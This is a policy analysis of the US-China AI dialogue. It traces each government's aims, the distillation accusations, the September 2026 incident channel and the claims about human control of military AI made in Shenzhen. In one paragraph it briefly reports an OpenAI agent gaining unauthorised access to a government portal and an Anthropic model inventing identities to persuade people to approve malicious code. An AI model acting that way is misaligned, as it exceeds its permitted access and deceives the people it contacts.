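The US government wanted help against a few dangers that both countries faced, but it did not want to slow its own companies or lose its lead in AI. The Chinese government also wanted to manage risks. In addition, it wanted Washington to treat it as an equal and hoped for looser American technology controls. Neither government published a list of aims for the dialogue, so the best evidence comes from their general AI policies and officials' speeches.

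### The American aims

The Trump administration set out its AI policy in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan* (The White House, 2025). The plan opens by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The White House reasoned that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's AI standards and gain economic and military power.

The US government therefore wanted other countries to build on American technology. The White House proposed exporting chips, models, software and standards together to any country willing to join an American "AI alliance", and warned that these countries would otherwise turn to America's rivals. The administration has since created the American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica for such exports, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*.

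The White House also wanted to counter Chinese influence in international bodies such as the United Nations. It complained that too many of these bodies' AI efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had let Chinese companies influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan's chapter on diplomacy contains no proposal for talks with China.

In 2025, the White House told its testing centre, CAISI, to examine whether frontier models might help with cyberattacks and weapons. It expected the risks in American models to be a "preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon have. So the administration was then worried largely about other states, but ten months later Bessent wanted China's help against criminals and terrorists.

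Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a testing procedure. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model's hacking skills make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to require licences for new models.

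The order also put the Treasury in charge of setting up a clearing house where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. This gave Bessent's department a domestic task close to the subject of his talks with China. But the tests that determine which models count as dangerous are classified, so American officials could presumably give their Chinese counterparts only a general description of them.

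The administration's dislike of binding rules had limits. Mark MacCarthy argued in July that the United States had in practice set up a licensing system for its own models (MacCarthy, 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*). The June ban on foreign users of Anthropic's best models supports his claim. Trump's government was willing to restrict a company, but it wanted to decide for itself, case by case. A rule negotiated with Beijing would have reduced that freedom.

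Bessent gave the most direct American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In May he had spoken only of keeping models from non-state actors. He also warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide" and made no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

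### The Chinese aims

Premier Li Qiang presented China's thirteen-element Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the same month the United States published its own plan. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* points out that the Chinese plan deals mainly with international governance, whereas much of the American one concerns domestic industry. Beijing wanted the United Nations at the centre, with shared standards, respect for each country's sovereignty, open-source development and fair access for poorer countries, according to PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*.

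Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned his audience, many of them from developing countries, of an AI "monopoly" (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*). A year later, on 16 July 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, and 29 countries became founding members, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, but the organisation had not yet settled its leadership and governance when SESEC published *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Most members were from Asia, Africa and Latin America, with some from Europe, so the United States was not among them.

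Besides offering membership, China used the 2026 conference to promise developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). The conference also produced two action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics.

The new organisation fits awkwardly with China's insistence that the United Nations should lead. Caixin Global (2026) reported that it is outside the UN system, and its headquarters are in Shanghai. Beijing can answer that the agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter and that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. But China also stands to gain from a forum where it has more influence than the United States. Wong (2026) argues in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that a country can strengthen its technological position by setting standards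 instead of following them, and the White House reasoned the same way in 2025.

The wish for equal standing is clearest in speeches. At the New York event where Bessent spoke in November, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, repeated the official formula of a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). He included science and technology among the fields in which China wanted more cooperation. Bessent also talked about reciprocity that evening, but he was discussing the whole relationship and listed trade results, including matching tariff cuts. He may have had market access in mind more than China's rank in AI.

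China has pressed for relief from technology controls mainly in protests to Washington, such as those in Geneva in 2024 and over DeepSeek in October 2026. Chinese scholars disagreed about whether the AI talks were the right place to press for it. The Fudan University researchers called chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the dialogue. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told AFP that handling chips in separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere" (*Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance*, carried by The Star).

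### Two Chinese essays from the week of the summit

Two essays published on 13 and 14 May give a fuller idea of what Chinese specialists wanted. Neither is official policy, as *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* cautions, but such essays help shape the debate inside China.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, writing in the state-run China Daily, conceded that the United States was ahead in frontier models, chips and cloud computing, but argued that it was using this lead to gain power over the rules (Cai, 2026, *Shared safety responsibility*). She shared Bessent's fear that AI could give "small, malign actors" destructive abilities that only states once had. She wanted cooperation to be based on the principles of reciprocity, boundaries and openness.

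She used "reciprocity" to mean that neither country should write the standards and then inspect the other. In her view, the two could compare how they classify risks, report accidents, test models and detect faked videos. But China could not accept one country's test results as an international standard, and a safety test should not become an excuse to examine a model's weights, training data or main engineering details.

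Her second principle, boundaries, would limit the talks to serious dangers such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, autonomous systems that escape control, and AI in nuclear command. Cai worried that governments would otherwise use "AI security" to justify restrictions on ordinary commercial AI, scientific exchange or the movement of skilled people. Openness meant letting other countries help write the rules through the United Nations and groups such as BRICS, which includes China and other large emerging economies. She also wanted the leading AI powers to help poorer countries get computing power, data and training.

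The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the think tank that called for "constructive strategic stability" in AI, was more concerned with extreme risks. In its essay, it cites the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review, and warns that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. It also argues that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to lead other countries towards an effective system of governance.

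The two essays are hard to reconcile on this last point. Cai did not want AI governance to become "a closed club of a few technological powers", while the think tank gave two powers a special role. Beijing could follow both by agreeing on safety measures with Washington and then taking them to the United Nations, but countries left out of the initial agreement might still feel that the rules had already been decided.

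### The aims side by side

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reduce shared dangers and misunderstandings while staying ahead | Manage risks, promote development and steady the wider relationship |
| Scope | Misuse, testing methods and serious incidents | AI governance and development, with technology controls as a complaint |
| Standing | A leader talking to a strong competitor | Two leading AI powers |
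| Who writes the standards | The United States, with countries that adopt its technology | All countries, with the United Nations as the main channel |
| Place of third countries | Allies and customers | Partners in governance who receive technology and training |

The disagreement about which country was in the stronger position was the easiest to live with, because officials could meet without settling it and each government could give its own public a flattering explanation for the talks. Bessent said China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

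Standards were a bigger problem. CAISI publishes tests of Chinese models, and the White House had also told it to check them for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. Cai's objection to one-sided testing applies directly to this work. American officials would have found it hard to stop the testing, because they had few other ways to learn what a foreign model could do.

The two governments were also competing for AI partners among the same third countries. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) noted that Chinese open models appealed to governments that wanted control over important technology without depending on an American supplier. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Southeast Asia had become a focus of both countries' search for partners. This competition did not rule out a safety agreement, but each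 government had reason to avoid wording that the other could present abroad as support for its own approach.

### The accusation of copying

On 23 April 2026, three weeks before the summit, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, that is, to train other models on their answers. Developers can legitimately do this with their own models, but Kratsios objected to foreign companies doing it secretly with American ones.

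Anthropic provided the most detailed public evidence, saying that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many accounts might have looked like ordinary customers. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in February.

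If these figures are right, they show large-scale copying, but not how much the Chinese companies gained from it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions on those companies, concedes that the public evidence comes from the American companies that say they were victims and does not establish how important distillation was to any particular Chinese developer. Kratsios wrote that the government had its own information, but the memo did not include it.

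The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that China denied the accusation. Moonshot also denied the later charge over Kimi K3. Such denials prove little, but the American side had not released records that outsiders could check.

Kratsios promised to share information with American companies and to "explore" ways of holding the foreign companies accountable, but he announced no penalties. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would require the government to list companies responsible for such copying and allow the president to sanction them. On 24 April the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

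The dispute overlapped with Bessent's aim of keeping dangerous abilities from non-state actors. Kratsios said that the copies were less capable than the originals, but that their makers could strip out the safety measures, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). If a Chinese company published such a model, a criminal could download some of the abilities that Anthropic had tried to restrict. Washington was therefore asking China to help contain powerful models while accusing Chinese companies of spreading their abilities.

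### Beijing's block on Meta

China also feared losing technology. On 27 April, four days after Kratsios's memo, China's main economic planning agency blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Manus's founders had started the company in China and moved it to Singapore in July 2025. Meta announced the purchase that December, and the agency opened a security review the following month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*.

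Meta was paying about $2 billion and had already begun to build Manus's technology into its own products. In a one-line decision, the agency prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. It gave no further explanation, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026). The Independent's *Meta's $2bn deal to buy AI startup Manus is blocked by China* (2026) called this a rare case of China undoing a completed deal. Chinese regulators had also reportedly barred Manus's co-founders from leaving the country.

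Beijing more likely imposed the block to stop Chinese companies from moving abroad and selling their technology to Americans than to answer the American accusation. The review had begun three months before the memo, although the memo could still have influenced the date of the decision.

The Manus case also weakens China's complaint about American restrictions. Cai had warned against letting security concerns limit the movement of skilled people, but her own government had reportedly stopped two entrepreneurs from travelling. Export controls affect far more companies than the Manus decision did, but both governments were using security powers to keep AI technology from the other.

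### Where the aims overlapped

The two governments' aims overlapped most on emergencies. Bessent wanted to prevent misunderstandings, and Cai listed incident reporting and crisis communication among the guardrails she wanted. Each government could warn the other about an accident without accepting a limit on its own developers or settling whose standards were better. The incident channel the governments agreed to in September fits both their aims.

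The two governments could probably also exchange testing methods, as long as the United States could keep its classified tests secret and China did not have to let American inspectors examine its companies' models. Neither government would have to accept the other's assessment of a model, and each would decide for itself what to do about a dangerous one.

Both governments worried about misuse by non-state actors, although Chinese scholars had been more explicit about it than their government. An agreement to exchange information about criminals would suit both sides. Beijing would find it much harder to promise not to publish the most capable models, and Washington would object to any version that gave China a say over American releases.

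Just Security suggested a possible bargain on copying. Chinese companies would stop and give commitments that the United States could verify, and Washington would hold back sanctions. But China denied the charge, so a promise to stop would look like a confession. The governments might avoid this with a rule that barred companies in both countries from mass use of fraudulent accounts. China would have some reason to want such a rule, since its officials were worried about the theft of Chinese AI technology.

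There was much less room for a deal on chips. Washington restricted China's access to them to preserve its lead, and China wanted them partly to reduce that lead, so no change in wording could satisfy both. The two governments could still cooperate on safety, but only if Beijing accepted an AI dialogue that did not ease the chip restrictions.

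## How did the promise become a formal dialogue in September 2026?

The two governments formally established the AI dialogue at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House published a sentence establishing it on 25 September 2026, and Beijing published a nearly identical one on 26 September. The governments gave the dialogue a name and a subject, set the month of its next meeting, and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The weekend before the visit, officials had prepared this in New York, where they discussed AI alongside trade.

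### A late start

Bessent had expected consultations to begin four to eight weeks after his Paris interview of 19 May, between 16 June and 14 July, but there is no record of official AI talks in that period. On 11 July, former officials were still arguing that talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may have persuaded sceptics in Washington, but it also gave Chinese officials a reason to say less once the talks began.

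News emerged on 21 July that officials from both countries planned to hold AI talks in September, before Xi's visit. The reports did not make clear who would lead them. Bessent was the obvious American choice because he had led the preparations in the spring. Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, was the only Chinese official whom reporters had named in connection with the AI talks.

The reasons for the delay are unclear. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to talk but had not publicly settled the topics, so their officials had to start with the basics. Relations over AI also worsened that summer, as Washington barred foreigners from using Anthropic's best models in June and accused Moonshot of copying one of them in July.

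By September the two governments were under more pressure to show progress. The researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei then called for stricter regulation of frontier AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Amodei argued that such regulation would require cooperation with China, although he also wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power.

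Both governments at first treated such warnings as a trick to help the other side. Trump called the fear that AI could threaten humanity's existence a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to give the United States an advantage. The same report found that the language had softened by the time of the visit.

The two governments also had real accidents to discuss. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities during a security test and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Both systems were American, so Washington could not present AI incidents as a danger only from China.

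### New York, 20 September

He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier, met Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on Sunday 20 September. A Xinhua report carried by China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Despite its headline, the report is about trade except for one sentence on AI at the end, which does not identify the issues.

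Almost everything else known about the AI part of the meeting comes from the American side. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating a direct channel for AI incidents. Stan adds that the US delegation proposed an alert system for incidents that amount to national security threats. American officials announced their plans for an incident line before the presidents met, so Washington went public first, as it had in May.

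The meeting took place almost eighteen weeks after Bessent's Paris interview. By then the talks had a more senior Chinese lead, since Vice Premier He ranks well above Liao. But He was in New York as China's chief trade negotiator, and the report names no AI specialist on either side. That left room for the talks to shift towards export controls, as researchers at Fudan University had expected.

### The visit and the two texts

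Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and held talks with Trump at the White House on the morning of the 24th. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout of the talks included a paragraph on AI, which its May readout had not. Xi said the two countries might compete in AI but could cooperate even more, and that they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He proposed that they continue their dialogue, exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse. He also said AI must stay under human control.

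This was the closest Xi had publicly come to Bessent's original aim. "Misuse" covers criminals and terrorists, although Xi did not mention them, and it could equally cover governments. His remark about not guarding against each other was probably aimed at export controls.

For another day, the presidents appeared to have agreed on nothing formal. On Friday afternoon, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, for the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. At 11:29 that night, the White House released its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Within seven hours, the Chinese government released a list of eight points, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign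 Affairs, 2026), which the State Council, China's cabinet, also published.

Officials had probably settled the wording earlier. Both lists include the phrase about exchanging views on "risks and benefits," and the Chinese ministry had already attributed it to Xi in its readout on Thursday evening, Washington time.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
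| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two governments' accounts match much more closely than in May, and this time both put AI on their official lists of results. Each also accepted a word that suited the other. China accepted "risk", which its Foreign Ministry had avoided in its May announcement, and the United States accepted "benefits", which Bessent had not mentioned when he described the protocol.

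The difference over the date is small, since a November meeting would satisfy both wordings. "By November" would also have allowed a meeting in October, while the Chinese wording specified November, when Xi was to host Trump and other leaders in Shenzhen.

"Next" implies that at least one exchange had already happened. The governments presumably meant the one in New York, although they could also have been counting the presidents' own conversation. However, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), a report from the Turkish agency Anadolu, described the November talks as the first.

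Neither government put in writing how often the dialogue would meet or which agencies would run it. Before the September talks, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, had recommended a standing arrangement based partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren concluded from such precedents that US–China talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The September agreement meets the last condition better than the other two. It sets one future date instead of a schedule, and its stated scope, "risks and benefits", could cover almost anything about AI.

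The texts also leave out best practices, non-state actors and the protocol Bessent had announced in May. According to The Express Tribune, he thought later discussions could cover protocols for responding to critical threats, including uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

### Where "super intelligence" came from

The American name was Trump's idea. He had complained about the term AI on social media, and in his speech to the UN General Assembly that September he proposed replacing it with "super intelligence". The State Department almost immediately issued instructions to its staff, according to the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

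AI researchers used the term "superintelligence" long before Trump did, although some reports credited him with coining it. They meant a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Coxon used it in that sense when he accused companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence". Trump applied it to all AI, including ordinary chatbots.

The White House wrote that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese list contains no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. On 28 September, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Xi may have accepted that Americans would use Trump's term, or not objected when Trump suggested it, but his government did not adopt it.

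This does little harm for now, because the White House made clear that SI and AI mean the same thing. But if a later US administration returned to the researchers' meaning, an American official could argue that a channel for "SI incidents" covered only the most extreme systems, while a Chinese official could point to a text that covered all of AI.

### What an incident channel needs

Contributors to Lawfare argued for a US–China hotline as a second layer of defence, to help the two countries respond to and contain incidents that safety measures fail to prevent. Some commentators compared the channel agreed in September to the Cold War's "red telephone", Berkowitz reported. The channel is less simple than that comparison suggests, because before anyone can use it, the governments have to agree on what counts as an incident, whether they must report one, who takes the call, and how the other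 side must respond. They published nothing on any of these points in September.

Consider the OpenAI agent that got into the Australian portal, and suppose that the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry.

The first question is what counts as an incident, which Stan and Berkowitz both noted the White House had not explained. Under the American proposal in New York, the case would count only if it threatened national security. Beijing might well say that any break-in at a ministry does, while Washington might regard an agent that mistakenly read a few public records as a minor fault. A definition that listed events, such as unauthorised access to a government network, could avoid some of this disagreement because it would not rely on each government's judgement of how serious they are.

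The governments then need a rule on notification. If reporting is optional, the US government could say nothing and hope that the Chinese government does not notice. A duty to report would need a deadline, and the US government would have to know about the break-in. It would depend on OpenAI for that, because the developer would normally find out first. Rossiyskaya Gazeta pointed out that American models had carried out cyberattacks on digital infrastructure in the United States and Mexico, and that their developers took some time to find out. The two governments would therefore need reporting rules for their own companies as well as for each other.

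Somebody also has to be available to take the call. For example, Barack Obama's White House announced that the United States and Russia would make formal inquiries about cybersecurity incidents through links set up in 1987 to reduce nuclear risks. Staff were on duty around the clock at the State Department in Washington and the Ministry of Defence in Moscow. The September texts name no office in Washington or Beijing. Bessent had pressed for the channel, but this does not mean the Treasury would run it.

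The existing lines between Washington and Beijing would be a poor substitute. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published in the newsletter logogram, explains that calls on the two defence ministries' telephone link require 48 hours' notice. By then an AI agent could have spread far beyond the first network. The people at either end also lack the expertise to judge how serious an AI incident is, so even an accurate report might leave the other side with the wrong impression.

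The last requirement is a reply. In the example, Chinese officials would want to know what the agent had been looking for, whether it had copied anything and whether OpenAI had stopped it. An American answer of "we are looking into it" might be honest but sound evasive. The two governments could agree in advance to acknowledge a message within, say, an hour and to send certain facts within a day. This matters because Beijing has left American calls on earlier hotlines unanswered during crises.

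How much of a reply the two governments need from each other depends on the kind of channel they want. The United States proposed an alert system, which works even if the recipient only reads the message. The published texts refer to a "communication channel", which suggests a conversation. An alert would be enough to tell Beijing that an American model had escaped, but Washington would need a reply if it discovered an attack from China and wanted to ask who was responsible.

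The Chinese list has a separate item under which the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. If an autonomous drone malfunctioned near a Chinese ship, officials would have to choose between the military line and the AI channel, and nothing published in September specifies which to use.

The governments may have discussed some of these points in private, but EconoTimes reported on 12 November that they were still developing the channel.

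### How far Washington was willing to go

Trump had lowered expectations before his talks with Xi. On the morning of the visit, he said AI would be a big topic but he wanted to leave its regulation as it was. That week, Greer, who had taken part in the New York meeting, said there were no specific new AI developments.

Neither remark contradicts the texts. The dialogue and the channel require no new rule for an American developer, so Trump could accept both without adding regulation. Greer may have spoken before the wording was final, or he may not have considered a plan for more talks a development. His remark is still informative because he had met He Lifeng four days before the summit and evidently did not regard AI as a major result.

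Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported dialogue with other countries but wrote on X that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. He also rejected "a globalist scheme of control". The United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. On 28 September Guo repeated China's call for a central UN role and described the talks with Washington as "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all". Beijing could present the dialogue as a step towards the kind of international system that Kratsios had ruled out.

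The press was mostly unimpressed by the summit. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), in The Manila Times, described it as "short on breakthroughs", with more pomp than substance. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported no major breakthrough, but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. It also reported that the Board of Trade, which the presidents had created in Beijing, had begun operating that week. The AI dialogue, which Bessent had ranked beside the trade and investment boards in May, had only just been named.

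## What did the leaders agree about AI in Shenzhen in November 2026?

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that humans must be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Trump said they both saw a need for "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. The Chinese readout of the meeting mentions neither point, though it records Xi's wish to keep AI under human control.

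### What Bessent expected

Bessent had set out his plans for the dialogue in his New York speech of 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

Bessent had also used the phrase "best practices" in May, but the aim then was to keep models away from non-state actors. Testing before release can still serve that aim, because it may show how much a model would help a criminal. Human judgment was a new subject for him, but it was close to what Xi had been saying about human control since July. Bessent may therefore have been shifting towards a subject on which China was more likely to agree with him.

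The speech also described the incident channel in more detail. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), either country would use it to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving "its models". That sounds like a duty to warn about one's own technology, but it may not include a right to ask about an attack by a model that nobody had yet identified.

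Bessent warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries, whose approaches would not always converge. But he also thought advances in AI would create a need for "new areas of risk management", so he seems to have expected the agenda to grow.

In Xinhua's report on the evening, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) left out the warning and the list of subjects. They wrote only that the two countries were "currently establishing" a dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The White House had declared the dialogue established more than six weeks earlier.

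Trump's support for it was uncertain. On 29 September, four days after that White House announcement, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Bessent's plan avoided this objection because comparing tests would not require companies to do anything.

### The meeting of 19 November

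The presidents met for about an hour on the sidelines of a summit of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding, a brief hug and a friendly opening in which Trump talked about Iran, the Strait of Hormuz, the Board of Trade and American farmers. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might want to build trust by starting with something easy.

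The Chinese readout has one sentence on AI from each president. Xi said the countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it always stays under human control. Trump called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). The Chinese text keeps the term "super intelligence" in Trump's sentence and uses "artificial intelligence" in Xi's.

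Both sentences are proposals. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the Chinese readout does not describe any specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on. The readout records that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The plan could include AI, but the readout does not mention this.

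Xi had also made his remark on human control before, at the White House in September, and The Business Times used it in the headline of *‘Under human control’* (2026). But the emphasis had changed since May, when the Foreign Ministry announced the dialogue without using the word "risk". By November, security risks were the main thing Xi raised about AI. He also asked for "coordination", which suggests the two governments acting in step and could go further than the exchange of views and the incident channel they had agreed on in September.

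### Trump's objection to global rules

Trump told the APEC leaders the same day that the United States would reject any "globalist regulation" to "control or stifle" the most advanced AI models. ABC News' *Trump teases meeting with Putin and Xi, rejects AI regulation* (2026) also quoted him calling the technology "almost completely good" but saying it had "some bad elements" that had to be managed very carefully. Xi urged the leaders to unite to keep trade and technology development open, according to the Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk of* (2026).

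Trump's position is compatible with the dialogue. He rejected rules from international bodies, and two governments can compare tests or report accidents without such rules. But his position conflicts with China's wish for the United Nations to lead.

At a White House press conference on 20 November, Trump said that the United States and China could work together on safeguards for "super intelligence". He also said, "Whoever wins SI wins", and indicated that he would keep the restrictions on advanced chips, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Shen and Wang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told the paper that Washington appeared to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage, which fairly describes Bessent's position since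 May.

The sharp contrast with 29 September may not reflect a change of policy. Trump had rejected working with Xi on "governing" AI, and he may see safeguards as something lighter. He had also changed his wording within a minute on the flight home from Beijing, so a single favourable remark from him is weak evidence of a decision.

### Where "minimum guardrails" came from

Some headlines after the meeting reported that the two leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from an interview Trump gave NBC on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In its account, Trump said that he and Xi were both strongly interested in the subject and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

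His exact words, including "minimum", may have been different, because BigGo Finance's quotations seem to have been translated into another language and back. BigGo Finance converts sums of money into yen, and it quotes Trump as crediting China with "limitless demand" for farm products, where Ng has "insatiable appetite".

Whatever the wording, Trump's remark describes an opinion he said the two men shared, not a measure that either government had promised to take. The phrase "agreed on minimum guardrails" makes it sound like a promised measure. Trump had talked about "standard guardrails" after the Beijing summit and had not explained those either.

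### Humans in military decisions

Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions. AsiaOne reported that he counted this among the major achievements of the trip. But he described the agreement in three ways that differ in meaning. The table compares them with Xi's sentence from the day before and with Xi and Biden's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

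| | Decisions covered | What the statement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Use of nuclear weapons | Humans keep control |
| Xi, 19 November 2026 | None named | AI stays under human control |
| Bessent on military decisions in general | "Any military decisions that SI makes" | Humans are "always" involved |
| Bessent on major actions | "Major military actions" | AI is not "autonomous" |
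| Bessent on launching operations | The launch of a "major military operation" | A human is involved |

If a commander approves an attack on an enemy fleet and leaves an AI system to choose which ships to hit, that version of the agreement would permit the attack, because a human was involved in launching it. A rule covering any military decision might forbid it, because the system would keep choosing targets without anyone's approval. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles raises the opposite problem. Hardly anyone would call one burst of fire a major action, but it is a military decision, and the crew may have only seconds to make it.

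Bessent did not define "major". The word could refer to the number of weapons, the expected deaths or the risk of escalation. A single autonomous drone that sank a patrol boat near Taiwan would be a small operation by most measures, yet it could start a war. It is also unclear whether a cyberattack on a power grid would count as military action.

If the agreement is real, it covers much more than the 2024 statement, since it extends to conventional weapons. But it also requires less, because a person can be "involved" just by pressing a button when a machine recommends it, while "control" implies that the person understands the decision and can refuse.

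The evidence for the 2026 agreement is also weaker than the evidence for the 2024 one. In 2024 both governments published nearly identical sentences, but the 2026 Chinese readout contains nothing about military decisions. Reuters' report of Bessent's interview, which AsiaOne carried, cites no text and quotes no Chinese official. Bessent said "when it says that both sides agree", which might refer to a document, but people also talk that way about unwritten understandings.

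Leaving the point out of one readout does not mean that China denies it. Beijing's main readout from Lima in 2024 also left out a point on military AI that a later Chinese account included. Xi's sentence on human control is also broad enough to cover weapons. Bessent may have been describing a private exchange that the Chinese chose not to publish, or he may have applied Xi's general remark to the armed forces. In the second case, the "agreement" would be little more than both leaders endorsing the same principle. Confirmation from the Pentagon or China's defence ministry would be stronger evidence than a treasury secretary's statement, because they would have to put the commitment into their orders.

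In Shenzhen that day, Trump and Xi also joined the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in a written declaration on peace. Shen and Wang reported that all three declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and that no country should ever start one, and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Shen and Wang's short summary of the declaration does not mention AI. In *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, Ordoñez (2026) judged for NPR that Trump had little to show from the meetings beyond a joint statement.

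Bessent argued that competition over AI would not affect the military agreement. This is plausible for large operations, which armed forces plan for days or weeks, so waiting for a person's approval puts them at little disadvantage. It is less plausible in fast combat, where the side that waits for a human may lose. Limiting the commitment to "major" operations would make it easier for both countries to accept, but would leave out many of the situations in which they are most tempted to automate the decision.

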